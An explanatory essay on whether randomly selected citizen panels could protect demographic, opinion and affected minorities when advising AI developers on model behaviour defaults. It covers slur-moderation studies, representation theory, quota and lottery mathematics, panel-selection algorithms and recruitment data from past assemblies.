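# Can randomly selected citizen panels protect minority interests in AI oversight?

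## How citizen panels work and what protecting a minority would mean

A citizen panel is a group of lay people, chosen by lottery, that considers a public question. This method of selection, called sortition, goes back to ancient Athens, and governments took it up again in the late twentieth century. Panels have since advised on abortion law, same-sex marriage, climate policy and urban planning. Several current proposals would give them a say over how AI models behave, for instance what a chatbot should refuse to write. A lottery can seat people who would never stand for election or get a job at an AI company. But if a panel mirrors the public, a small minority will usually hold only a small share of the seats. Whether a panel would better protect such a group depends on how the panel works and on what "protect" means.

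### Assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a citizen panel that hears evidence, deliberates over several days and votes on joint recommendations. Its members try "to find common ground", according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes the method. DemocracyNext charts 733 assemblies and similar processes between 1986 and October 2023, using figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Depending on its size and country, an assembly may also be called a citizens' jury, panel or council.

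The political scientist James Fishkin proposed a different form, the deliberative poll, in 1988. A random sample of people fills in a questionnaire, reads briefing material, talks in small groups with a moderator, asks experts questions and then fills in the same questionnaire again. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and the result is the two sets of answers.

If an assembly passes a recommendation that 30 per cent of its members voted against, their dissent may appear only as a figure in an appendix. A deliberative poll includes the minority's answers in its main result, but whoever ordered the poll can still act on the majority view alone.

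### One panel, from the letters to the report

Suppose an AI company sells a language model that social media platforms use to screen posts. The company wants advice on what the model should do with a post that contains a slur when the platform has given no instructions. The company is the commissioner, the body that sets up the panel and receives its recommendations, and it controls the budget, timetable and wording of the question. The same hundred people would have a different discussion if asked "Should the model block slurs?" than if asked "How should the model tell abuse from friendly use?"

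The company hires a recruiter, often a specialist non-profit or a polling firm, which sends letters to 12,000 randomly chosen households. About 400 people volunteer. The recruiter then fills 100 seats from this pool through a second lottery, subject to quotas that set a minimum and maximum number of seats for people of a given age, sex, region and so on. The commissioner and the recruiter usually decide together which characteristics get a quota. If a group has no quota, its number of seats depends on chance.

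The members then meet over, say, four weekends. An organising team, sometimes with an outside advisory board, picks the experts and campaigners who give evidence. Members can question these witnesses, and in some assemblies they can ask for others. Facilitators run the discussion tables, decide who speaks next and write down what they take to be the main points. They often turn those notes into draft recommendations. Some organisers now use software for part of this work.

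On the last weekend the members amend the drafts and vote. The organisers have normally set the decision threshold in advance. This is the share of votes a recommendation needs to pass, such as a bare majority or 80 per cent. The report then goes to the company, which decides what to do with it. The members therefore control only their own questions, what they say in discussion, some of the drafting and their votes.

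### Behaviour documents and defaults

The panel's advice would most likely go into a behaviour document, which is a developer's written statement of how its models should act. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution.

The companies currently write these texts themselves and make the final decisions, though they take comments from outsiders. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed wording, and staff from several departments approve the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company also collects public feedback. It reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*) and asked the public where they disagreed with the new balance (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI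 rulebook around five core values*). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as authors, and acknowledges outside reviewers.

Most of such a document is adjustable. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can switch off, from defaults, which apply until somebody changes them. Askell and colleagues make a similar distinction. For example, Claude gives balanced accounts of controversial topics by default, but a website for debate practice may turn that off.

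A default can harm a small group if the people it suits badly don't know it exists or can't change it. In the invented case, the platform can change the default, but the person whose post is removed can't, and may never learn which model removed it.

A model is pulled towards the majority because of its scale. It gives much the same answer to everyone who sends much the same message, so Askell and colleagues describe its decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". They suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending one message and asking which reply would be best across all of them. Suppose that 950 people on a platform would see slightly less abuse if the model flagged every slur, but another 50 would keep losing harmless posts. More people would benefit from flagging than would be harmed. The total benefit would also exceed the total harm unless each of the 50 lost more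 than 19 times what each of the others gained. Askell and colleagues don't endorse either way of deciding. They include the protection of vulnerable groups and fair treatment of all individuals among the values that Claude should weigh, but they don't assign weights to them.

Slurs are a real example of the problem, because some of the people they target have reclaimed them and use them among themselves with affection or pride. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four purpose-built moderation systems and four general language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three such words. At least five members of the relevant community had already judged each post. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the three words, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and nearly all of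 them scored below zero for the n-word. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers had designed it to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. Most of the models tested date from around 2024, so newer ones may well do better. Still, the systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed and best on the b-word, which people of all kinds now use casually.

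### Three kinds of minority, and people outside the room

"Minority" can mean several things in this example. Black users are a demographic minority, a group outnumbered in the population and defined by a characteristic such as ethnicity, disability or religion. The panel members who vote against flagging every slur may be an opinion minority, meaning people outnumbered on the question being decided, whatever their characteristics. The users who would lose posts are an affected minority, a small group that a decision harms most, whether or not any of its members are on the panel.

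These groups overlap less than one might expect. A Black member may never use the word and may want it removed from the platform. A white member who cares strongly about free speech may vote with the people whose posts could be removed. An ethnicity quota therefore guarantees seats for a demographic minority but does not determine how many members hold the minority opinion.

Some affected minorities, such as people with dwarfism, have so few members that a panel of 100 will almost never include one. For *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts and advocacy organisations on guidelines for how AI-generated pictures should show people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision. The experts then checked 1,200 pictures for each group, all of which had passed general-purpose safety filters. They found that 37.5 per cent broke the dwarfism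 guidelines, for instance by showing adults as children or fantasy figures, and 32.2 per cent broke the guidelines for people who are blind or have low vision. A randomly selected panel could approve the general filters without any member noticing that they miss these problems.

Others are missing because they are outside the population the recruiter draws from. Some citizens' assemblies admit only people with the right to vote, which excludes most non-citizens, while others take any resident. The minimum age is usually between 15 and 18, yet children use chatbots, and OpenAI has a separate set of principles for users under 18. The largest excluded group is users in other countries. A company may ask 100 Americans about a default and then apply it in Lagos and Manila, where the same word may have a different history or none.

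### Four tests of protection

People who argue about whether panels "include" minorities are often talking about different things. Four tests keep them apart:

- Presence: members of the minority are in the room.
- Voice: they speak, and the others take in what they have to say.
- Influence: their participation changes the result.
- Outcome: the minority is better protected once somebody has acted on the result.

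The best-known arguments for presence concern elected parliaments. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, answered the title's question with a "contingent yes". On this account, a representative who shares a group's experience does most good in certain circumstances. One is mistrust, where members of the group will talk more frankly to one of their own. Another is what Mansbridge calls uncrystallized interests, where nobody has yet worked out what the group wants on some issue, so the representative must draw on experience. Presence also helps where a group has a history of political subordination, or where its members doubt that the institution has any right to govern them, because seeing people like themselves in office can change beliefs about who is able to rule. Presence can conflict with other values, and Mansbridge thought the trade-off most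 worthwhile in these settings.

Anne Phillips made a related argument in *The Politics of Presence* (1995). She argued that people who have been shut out need to be present during negotiations, because agendas leave things out and new options come up along the way. If every group's wishes were already formed and on the agenda, it would hardly matter who spoke for them. Both arguments seem to apply well to AI defaults, since few communities can have a worked-out position on how a content filter should treat their slang.

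Citizen panels fit less closely, because voters can remove a legislator, but no group chooses a panel member or can call one to account. One or two members also can't represent the range of views in a community whose members disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing a slur against their own group, with 100 posts for each word. Agreement among annotators of the same word was very low, at 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. The researchers recruited the annotators through networks for people working in AI and did not try to make them representative. Even so, a panel that heard one Black member's view on the n-word could easily have heard a different view from another.

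The doubts about deliberation itself concern voice. Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, argued in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) that people can have a seat and still suffer what she called internal exclusion, because the others treat their way of speaking as out of place. When a discussion is expected to be calm, orderly and general, it favours people whose schooling or profession taught them to talk like that. Young wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as proper contributions too. In the slur panel, a member who explains what the word means between cousins is telling a story, and the panel may give it less weight than the experts' charts.

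Lynn Sanders went further in "Against Deliberation" (1997), arguing that listeners discount some speakers however good their reasons are. She cited research on American juries, in which men and people of higher status did more of the talking. She also argued that the search for common ground makes the problem worse because it favors concerns that most people already share. As an alternative, she proposed testimony, in which people state their own perspective without being asked to make it part of a joint position. If she is right, seeking common ground, which DemocracyNext includes in its definition of an assembly, puts the people with the most unusual problems at a disadvantage.

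A panel could get past all these obstacles and still fail the test of outcome. Suppose 13 of the 100 members in the invented case are Black, roughly the share in the United States. The panel leans towards flagging every slur at first. Then several of the Black members describe how they use the word, the others listen, and the panel votes for a rule that reclaimed language is not a violation. The Black members have had presence, voice and influence. The company adds the rule to the model's policy.

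Chance and Chang tried almost exactly this with ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model that reads a written policy. When they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model would remove fewer harmless posts, but it had become no better at telling the two kinds apart, so more real abuse of the same community could stay up. Two of the general models, Llama 3 and WildChat, agreed less with the community's judgments after the researchers gave them fuller definitions. WildGuard offered no way to add a definition, so a company with a similar filter could accept and publish the panel's full recommendation and still flag every reclaimed post.

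## What lotteries and quotas can guarantee

Suppose an organiser draws panel members at random from the population and everyone agrees to serve. Real recruitment never works like this, but the case shows how likely a random draw is to leave out a small group. A group that makes up a share p of the population will have no member on a panel of n people with probability (1 − p)^n. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, that probability is about 37 per cent on a panel of 100 and about 67 per cent on a panel of 40.

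A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would average one seat on a randomly selected panel of 100, but 74 per cent of such panels would have at most one member of the group. An organiser who wanted a 95 per cent chance of seating at least one would need a panel of 299. Even a panel of 1,000 would usually include nobody from a very small group. If one person in 10,000 has a certain condition, about 90 per cent of panels that size would have no member with it.

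A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population will almost certainly have at least one member on a randomly selected panel of 100. But panel members do much of their talking at small tables, and a table of eight has a 66 per cent chance of including nobody from the group. If a panel of 96 has five members from the group, at least seven of its 12 tables will have none, however the organisers arrange the seating.

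### Votes, thresholds and the majority

A group that votes together can block a proposal only if its share of the seats is larger than one minus the decision threshold. On a 100-member panel with an 80 per cent threshold, it needs 21 seats. The table shows how often a simple lottery would give enough seats to a group that makes up 15 per cent of the population, at different thresholds.

| Votes needed to pass, out of 100 | Seats needed to block | Chance that a 15 per cent group gets them |
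|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | practically zero |
| 67 | 34 | about 2 in a million |
| 80 | 21 | about 7 per cent |
| 90 | 11 | about 90 per cent |

A proportional quota removes the 7 per cent chance of getting at least 21 seats, because it limits the group to between 14 and 16. The calculations also depend on the group voting as one, which is doubtful for the communities in the slur research, whose members often disagreed about words aimed at them.

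Blocking protects a minority only against changes. In the slur case, the model may already flag every use of the word, so people whose posts are removed need the panel to pass a new rule. If 15 members want that rule, they must win over 36 of the other 85 under a bare majority, and 65 under an 80 per cent threshold. A high threshold therefore makes it harder for a panel to do a minority new harm or to undo an existing one. It may also change the discussion, which experiments can test.

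A panel that matches the population will usually have the same majority. Suppose 60 per cent of the public wants an AI model to flag every slur. The other 40 per cent would hold at least half the seats on about 13 per cent of randomly selected 40-person panels and about 3 per cent of 100-person panels. On a panel of 1,000, this would practically never happen. A larger panel is therefore more likely to include members of a minority, but also more likely to have them outnumbered at the start. If no one changed their mind before voting, a representative panel would usually give the same result as a referendum. A panel can do better for the minority only if discussion changes some votes, or if other rules limit what the majority can decide.

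### The case that panels are too small

Some critics doubt that panels mirror the public accurately. Spada and Peixoto, who both advocate panels, argue in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (2025) that organisers should stop justifying them by their representativeness. In the OECD's data, the median panel had 40 members, and three-quarters had fewer than 78. If 60 per cent of the public supports a policy, support will be between about 45 and 75 per cent in 95 out of 100 random samples of 40 people. The political scientist Robert Dahl, an early proponent of the idea, imagined perhaps a thousand citizens deliberating for a year.

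Their second objection would apply to a panel of any size. Once panel members start talking, their answers are no longer independent, and another hundred people might have reached a different conclusion. Spada and Peixoto compare a panel to one group in a medical trial that treats whole groups at a time. Researchers need many groups to learn the treatment's average effect. An organiser would likewise have to run several independent panels on the same question and combine their results, which Spada and Peixoto had never seen anyone do. They add that population lists leave people out and that most people refuse the invitation, so a larger sample could still be biased.

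For minorities, the most telling part of the argument concerns people who share several characteristics. Dividing age, income, education and region into five equal categories each, and adding two genders, gives 5^4 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel would need at least 1,250 members to seat one person from each. If membership of a 10 per cent minority replaces one of the five-way characteristics, the minimum rises to 2,500. For a 1 per cent minority, it rises to 25,000. In an earlier blog post, *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations*, Peixoto and Spada asked for 370 people in each of the 2,500 combinations, roughly what a survey needs for a five-point margin of error, or 925,000 people in total.

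This standard is very demanding. Few organisers would try to seat every combination, and on most questions many of the combinations will not differ in ways that matter. But the sums do show that a panel of 100 can meet its quotas without representing intersectional groups, contrary to a common claim. According to Spada and Peixoto, recruiters with about 50 seats often advise clients to fix two or three characteristics strictly and balance the rest loosely. Age, education and gender alone make 50 combinations.

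The philosopher Cristina Lafont argued that panel members who change their minds can no longer claim to speak for a public that has not. James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, replied that a panel is meant to improve on the public's raw opinions rather than reproduce them. That answers Lafont better than it answers the worry about small groups, because if discussion is what changes opinions, it matters a great deal who is there to make the arguments.

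Another defence relies on high thresholds. If 80 per cent of a panel supports a proposal, the sample could overstate public support by almost 30 points and a majority of the public would still agree. Spada and Peixoto answer with a case in which a panel must choose between A and B, but the people who know what is wrong with A are missing. Nobody makes their argument, and A passes with far more than 80 per cent. A high threshold doesn't help if the panel never hears the objection. This seems to me the strongest point in the exchange for an affected minority, which is often small enough to be missing from the panel altogether.

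The most modest defence of panels is that they are more diverse than open meetings, which tend to attract older, educated people who like speaking in public. Spada and Peixoto accept this but point out that panels spend far more on recruitment. They know of only one study that compared random invitations with open ones, by Griffin and colleagues in 2015, and it found little difference in inclusiveness. Spada and Peixoto acknowledge that one study can't settle the matter.

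They would keep panels, but for two narrower reasons. The first is that panels can include people whom earlier processes missed. In Vancouver in 2014, the Canadian firm MASS LBP reserved places for renters on the Grandview-Woodland assembly because an earlier planning process had failed to recruit them. The second is that a lottery keeps organised groups from taking over. When the Obama White House invited questions online, about 92,000 people posted them, and seven of the ten most popular in the budget section concerned legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a pressure group. A lottery makes such campaigns much harder, but it also keeps out small groups that have organised for good reason. The disability organisations that helped to check AI-generated pictures would get no more seats than anyone else, and would have to take part as witnesses, if the organisers called them.

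### From the pool to the panel

Quotas are the usual remedy for bad luck in the draw. Selection with quotas, or stratified selection, takes several steps. Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly held in 2020, illustrates most of them. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the assembly's data, obtained from the Sortition Foundation, the non-profit that recruited the members.

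The first step is a lottery for invitations. The Sortition Foundation wrote to 30,000 random households, which contained an estimated 60,000 eligible people. This step can be harder in countries without a central population register, such as Germany, where organisers have to ask each municipality for names. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) introduces methods for sending 20,000 letters to residents of no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident the same chance of receiving one. Even with equal chances, a community concentrated in a few towns could get many letters in one draw and none in the next.

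Climate Assembly UK filled its 110 seats from a pool of 1,715 people, about 2.9 per cent of those reached. Pool members reported their own age, gender, education and other characteristics. A medium-sized assembly typically has 20 to 30 quotas, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026).

A computer then looks for valid panels, meaning sets of volunteers of the right size that meet every quota at once. This is hard because each volunteer counts towards several quotas. Someone who fills the last place for women, for example, may also push her region over its maximum. Sometimes no valid panel exists. In Climate Assembly UK, people who were "not at all concerned" about climate change had a proportional share of 6.5 seats, but only four of the volunteers that Flanigan and colleagues analysed were in this category. No selection method could have given this opinion minority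 six seats, because the pool had too few of them before any algorithm ran.

If any panels meet the quotas, the last step is a lottery among them. Each panel is assigned a probability of being drawn, and a volunteer's chance of a seat is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include that person. Many lotteries can satisfy the same quotas, but they can give members of small groups very different chances of a seat.

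### How a group disappears although every quota is met

In a hypothetical population, half the people are women, and 20 per cent of both women and men are disabled. An organiser wants a panel of 20 with exactly ten women and four disabled people, and 40 people volunteer.

| Group | Proportional share of 20 seats | Volunteers | Seats on one valid panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled women | 8 | 19 | 10 |
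| Disabled women | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-disabled men | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Disabled men | 2 | 7 | 4 |

The panel in the last column meets both quotas, with ten women and four disabled people, but it has no disabled women. An organiser who checked one characteristic at a time would also see no problem with the pool, since half the volunteers are women and 20 per cent are disabled.

About 11 billion panels would satisfy these quotas, and exactly half of them include the one disabled woman. A lottery that gave every valid panel the same probability would seat her half the time. So would a lottery that gave all 40 volunteers an equal chance, since there are 20 seats. Both lotteries are fair to her as an individual, but her group should have two seats and gets at most one, because other disabled women did not volunteer or never received a letter.

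The organiser could add a quota for disabled women, but there are too many combinations of characteristics to give each one a quota. De Azevedo and Gölz note that organisers often don't know what share of the population a complex combination makes up. Someone has to decide which combinations matter for the question before the panel holds the discussion that might have shown this.

### Comparing the lotteries

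Until a few years ago, the Sortition Foundation used a greedy method, which fills a panel step by step, choosing at each step what seems most useful for meeting the quotas and starting again if it gets stuck. It finds valid panels but doesn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected. Flanigan and colleagues tested it on a simulated population of 60 million, built from survey data and the Climate Assembly UK pool. Some people had less than half the chance they would have had in an equal lottery, while others had 1.3 times that chance. The method did too little for people who belonged to several groups that rarely volunteer, which describes many intersectional groups.

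Their own method tries to equalise chances across the whole population, including people who never volunteer. If person i has a probability q_i of volunteering, the method sets that person's chance of being picked from the pool in proportion to 1/q_i. Somebody from a group in which 1 per cent volunteer is then four times as likely to get a seat from the pool as somebody from a group in which 4 per cent do. The two differences cancel out, and both people had about the same chance at the start. For a panel of k members the formula is:

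π_i = k × (1/q_i) ÷ Σ_j (1/q_j)

where the sum runs over everyone in the pool. In the simulation this brought people's chances close to equal.

Nobody can observe q_i, so Flanigan and colleagues estimated it by comparing the pool with a general survey. Their model treats each characteristic as a separate reason not to volunteer and multiplies the effects, so it could miss a barrier that affects only disabled women. In the example above, where the pool matches the population on gender and on disability, the model would make no correction.

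The method's guarantees for small groups are also weak. On the 110-seat Climate Assembly UK panel, it guaranteed each category only about half its proportional seats, minus six. A 5 per cent group's proportional share would be five or six seats, so the method did not guarantee it any. The results were better in practice, with no category more than four seats from its expected number.

Flanigan and colleagues published a different approach in *Nature* in 2021, and organisers now use it widely. It considers only the people who volunteered and makes their chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. The best-known version, Leximin, first makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This can help groups without a quota, because a group's expected number of seats is the sum of its members' chances. If 20 volunteers share an unlisted characteristic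 and each has at least a 5 per cent chance, the group will get at least one seat on average.

Giving individuals equal chances doesn't determine who serves together. Leximin's software usually builds its lottery from a small selection of the valid panels, which may leave out some combinations of people. De Azevedo and Gölz therefore proposed making the lottery as random as possible, which they call maximum entropy. With no other conditions, this means giving every valid panel the same probability. This is equivalent to drawing 100 volunteers at random, checking the quotas, and repeating the draw until a panel passes. Repeating the draw would take far too long, so their program goes through the volunteers one by one and counts how many valid panels remain possible with and without each person.

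They tried the method on 86 real pools, mostly from Britain, Canada and Australia, and it produced a panel for 78 of them. All eight failures involved quotas on at least eight characteristics, so a commissioner who keeps adding quotas to protect more groups may make this kind of lottery impossible to run. The next table compares the method with three others. Goldilocks is a later relative of Leximin that is also designed to avoid giving anyone a very high chance of selection. The figures for the lowest chance cover the 47 pools on which all the methods finished, and the figures for variety cover 39.

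| Method | Lowest chance of any volunteer, average | Lowest chance, median pool | Variety of combinations on the panel (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.908 |
| Leximin | 8.0% | 5.2% | 0.823 |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 5.0% | 0.830 |
| Maximum entropy | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.914 |

Leximin gives the volunteer least likely to be chosen a much better chance, while maximum entropy puts a wider range of people on the panel. The two aims are partly compatible. When de Azevedo and Gölz kept each person's chance under Leximin as a target and otherwise made the lottery as random as possible, variety rose to 0.910. That version takes more computing, and they were able to complete it for only 48 of the 86 pools.

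Researchers also tested how panels represent characteristics left out of the quotas. They removed one characteristic at a time, such as age, ran the selection, and checked whether the panel still met the missing quotas by luck. Under the standard versions of Leximin and Goldilocks, the chance was often exactly zero, because every panel in the lottery had too many or too few people from some category. Maximum entropy did better, but it stays as close to a plain draw from the pool as the quotas allow. If few disabled women volunteer, it isn't designed to favour those who do.

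In *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, Ebadian and Micha (2024) start from the groups people would form for themselves. They measure how similar any two people are across many characteristics. They call a panel proportional if no group large enough to deserve a certain number of seats could pick that many representatives who would all suit its members better. Economists call this condition the core. Their algorithm gathers similar people into clusters, each worth one seat, and draws one person from every cluster, while giving everyone in the population the same overall chance of being chosen.

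A panel that meets this condition exactly may not exist, so the algorithm guarantees an approximation. No group large enough for its own representatives could bring all its members more than six times closer to the people who represent them by choosing different panel members. The researchers tested the algorithm with 40-seat panels and American census data. About 8.3 per cent of the population shared the same five recorded characteristics, enough for three seats. A simple lottery gave this group fewer than three seats in 36 per cent of trials, while the new algorithm always gave it at least three.

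This approach comes closer than ordinary quotas to protecting groups that nobody has named, but only if they are large enough. On a 40-seat panel, a group must make up at least 2.5 per cent of the population to be entitled to a seat. Whoever chooses the characteristics and their weights also decides which people count as similar. Ebadian and Micha tested the approach on census and survey records, assuming that everyone chosen would serve. They explain how to turn their clusters into quotas for a pool of volunteers, but did not test that version.

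### The incentive to misreport

If the organiser in the small example adds a rule that at least one member must be a disabled woman, the only volunteer who qualifies is guaranteed a seat. But if another volunteer falsely claims to be a disabled woman, the organiser can meet the quota without seating one, even though the form would show the group as present.

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) explains why Leximin makes this worse. Leximin raises the lowest chances of selection without regard to the highest. If including people with a rare combination of characteristics gives others a better chance, Leximin may put those people on every panel. A volunteer who guesses the right combination and claims to have it can go from an ordinary chance to a guaranteed seat.

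An alternative called Minimax makes the highest chance as low as possible, which leaves much less to gain from lying. Unfortunately it often gives many volunteers no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan designed Goldilocks as a compromise. It minimises

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + γ × (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

where γ sets how much weight the lowest chance gets. In real pools, with γ at 1, it came close to Leximin's lowest chance and to Minimax's highest chance at the same time.

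The mathematical protection against lying is strongest when many volunteers share each combination of characteristics, since one more false claim then makes little difference. It fails for rare minorities. De Azevedo and Gölz prove a similar result for maximum entropy under comparable assumptions, but the problem often remains in their data. In the median pool, the volunteer with the best chance was certain or almost certain of a seat under all four methods in the table, because of the quotas and the shortage of some kinds of volunteers.

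### Drop-outs and alternates

A panel that meets every quota on the day of the lottery can miss several by the first meeting, often months later, because some members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined drop-outs from 3 American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. The researchers suggest that people with less money find it harder to cope when childcare falls through or an employer changes a shift.

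Organisers therefore choose alternates to replace missing members, and must do so before they know who will drop out. Some pick a complete second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others seat extra people from groups whose members they expect to drop out.

Matching one quota at a time doesn't work well here either. If the disabled woman in the example gets a seat and then drops out, the panel is one person short on both the quota for women and the quota for disabled people. Only another disabled woman could fill both gaps on her own, and the pool has none.

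The method of Assos and colleagues uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out. It then simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts and looks for the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. For each quota, it divides the number of missing or surplus members by the maximum number allowed. Losing one of two members from a small group counts as 0.5, compared with 0.02 for losing one of 50 from a large group. This scoring favours small groups, provided they have a quota.

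When the researchers assumed that their estimated dropout probabilities were correct, the method needed only half as many alternates as panel members to do as well as an organiser who could wait until people dropped out and then choose replacements from the whole pool. They also tested it on the actual dropouts from the three American assemblies. It did best in one, but in the other two a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did better, probably because the estimates were poor. Both versions usually beat the simpler methods that resemble current practice.

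The method is less fair in one respect, because it picks the alternates without a lottery. It may favour volunteers from groups that rarely drop out, and someone who knows how it works could misreport their characteristics to become an alternate. Assos and colleagues suggest drawing lots among several equally good sets of alternates, but some pools may have only one such set.

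## Recruitment records: who takes part and who is missing

All of these selection methods choose among volunteers, and most people who receive an invitation never answer it. Recruitment records from past assemblies show some of the ways that people who answer differ from those who don't.

### Response rates

The table follows three British assemblies from letters to seats. The Sortition Foundation recruited for all of them.

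| Assembly | Letters | Volunteers | Volunteers per 100 letters | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK | 30,000 | 1,748 | 5.8 | 110 |
| University College London, on British democracy | 20,000 | 344 | 1.7 | 75 |
| Coventry, on arts and culture | 15,000 | 253 | 1.7 | 50 |

Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* gives the usual British response rate as 3 to 7 per cent of letters. Gill and Lord's *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality*, an analysis for the Sortition Foundation, gives the figures for the other two assemblies, both well below that range. Rates in other countries can be much higher. A 2017 study cited in an article in The Conversation found an average of 15 per cent, with rates ranging from 4 per cent for the most demanding processes to 30 per cent in a couple of exceptional cases.

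When few people volunteer, small groups are the most likely to be missing from the pool. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population and volunteers at the average rate would have about 17 people in the climate pool but only three or four in the democracy pool. If its members volunteered at a third of the average rate, the democracy pool would probably contain one of them or none.

Some people are never invited. Of 29 assemblies held in nine European countries in 2020 and 2021, almost 80 per cent recruited by writing to randomly chosen households, which leaves out anyone who is sleeping rough. One assembly let only one person per household accept and did not draw lots to decide who it would be. That reduced the chance of selection for people in large households, and the place may often have gone to the family member most used to dealing with officials.

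### Who volunteers

For Climate Assembly UK, Flanigan and colleagues estimated how each characteristic affected a person's chance of volunteering. A high level of education raised it most, followed by being older, living in an urban area, being male and not being white. Demographic minorities are therefore not always less likely to volunteer. The volunteer least likely to accept had an estimated chance of 0.78 per cent.

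But a minority can volunteer at a good rate and still be represented mainly by its better-educated members. Gill and Lord compared the education of volunteers with that of the population, both overall and within ethnic groups. In the democracy pool, the proportion with higher-level qualifications was about 2.2 times that in the population, and the ratio was about the same among Black volunteers and among non-white volunteers as a whole. People with few or no qualifications had only 31 per cent of their proportionate share of the whole pool, and only 16 per cent among non-white volunteers.

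In Coventry the corresponding figure was about 40 per cent for every group, so ethnicity seemed to make no difference there, although the pool included no Black people without qualifications. Gill and Lord consider the evidence of a combined effect limited. Both pools were small, and Gill and Lord compared them with 2011 census data for England and Wales rather than for the United Kingdom or Coventry.

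### What organisers count

Nearly all of the 29 European assemblies set quotas for gender, age and place of residence. Many added education, ethnic group, socio-economic status or attitude to the topic. Ireland's national assembly of 2016 to 2018 used gender, age, social class and region, but not ethnicity. Unusually, a panel on energy demand near Manchester, described in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), also had quotas for disability and political views. The Irish assembly, the Manchester panel and Climate Assembly UK had no quotas for religion or sexual orientation.

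Recruitment categories are often broad. Climate Assembly UK divided ethnicity into "White" and "BAME" (Black, Asian and minority ethnic). It seated 18 BAME people, slightly more than their share, but the quota would have allowed all 18 to have roots in the same country. The lowest social class in the Irish categories combined unemployed people, full-time carers, homemakers, pensioners living on a state pension and people too ill to work, so pensioners alone could have filled its seats.

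Combining categories can also hide a shortage. Climate Assembly UK reported that people who were "not very" or "not at all" concerned about climate change were together slightly over-represented, by three people. The "not very concerned" had 16 members, or 14.5 per cent of the panel compared with 9.3 per cent of the population. But the "not at all concerned", whose opinion was furthest from the majority's, had three members, about half their proportional share.

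Panels usually resemble the population on the characteristics that organisers count. Full membership data exist for 21 of the 29 European assemblies, and all 21 came close to matching the population. The *Evaluation of CAUK*, which assessed the British climate assembly, found that older, educated white men, who often dominate other kinds of political participation, did not dominate the assembly. Members' views on climate change before the assembly were also broadly representative. However, the assembly had quotas for both education and climate attitudes, and panels without such quotas have been less representative.

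### Why a quota doesn't settle who fills the seats

Suppose 1,000 members of a minority receive invitations, and 200 of them are confident about speaking in public. If 6 per cent of the confident people and 1 per cent of the others accept, the pool has 12 confident volunteers and eight others. Confident people make up a fifth of the minority but three-fifths of its volunteers, so if the quota gives the group five seats, about three will go to them. A larger quota would add more people from the same mix.

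Luxembourg's national climate assembly of 2022, which had 60 members and 40 substitutes, shows how large such differences can be. People with only Luxembourg nationality made up 53 per cent of both the members and the population. But 43 per cent of members found politics very interesting, compared with 24 per cent of the public, and 80 per cent were satisfied with the government, compared with 60 per cent. About three-quarters of members put protecting the environment ahead of jobs and economic opportunities, while the public was split roughly in half. Education had no quota, and people with at most an upper secondary education held 36 per cent of the places, compared with their 46 per cent share of the population. These figures don't show how the non-nationals on the panel differed from other non-nationals, but Talukder and Pilet found in 2021 that willing participants from less privileged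 groups were also unusually engaged in politics.

Quotas for one characteristic might correct the balance on another, since age, education and party are all related to people's opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested this with a pool of 1,151 British survey respondents. They drew 250 panels of 40 people from the pool under each of several sets of quotas, and checked how well the panels matched the pool's level of concern about climate change. They measured error as the share of seats that would have to go to someone with a different level of concern for the match to be exact.

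| Quotas used | Average error | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple lottery) | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic characteristics | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| The same seven, plus party | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| The same seven, plus party and climate concern | 3.5% | 1.4 |

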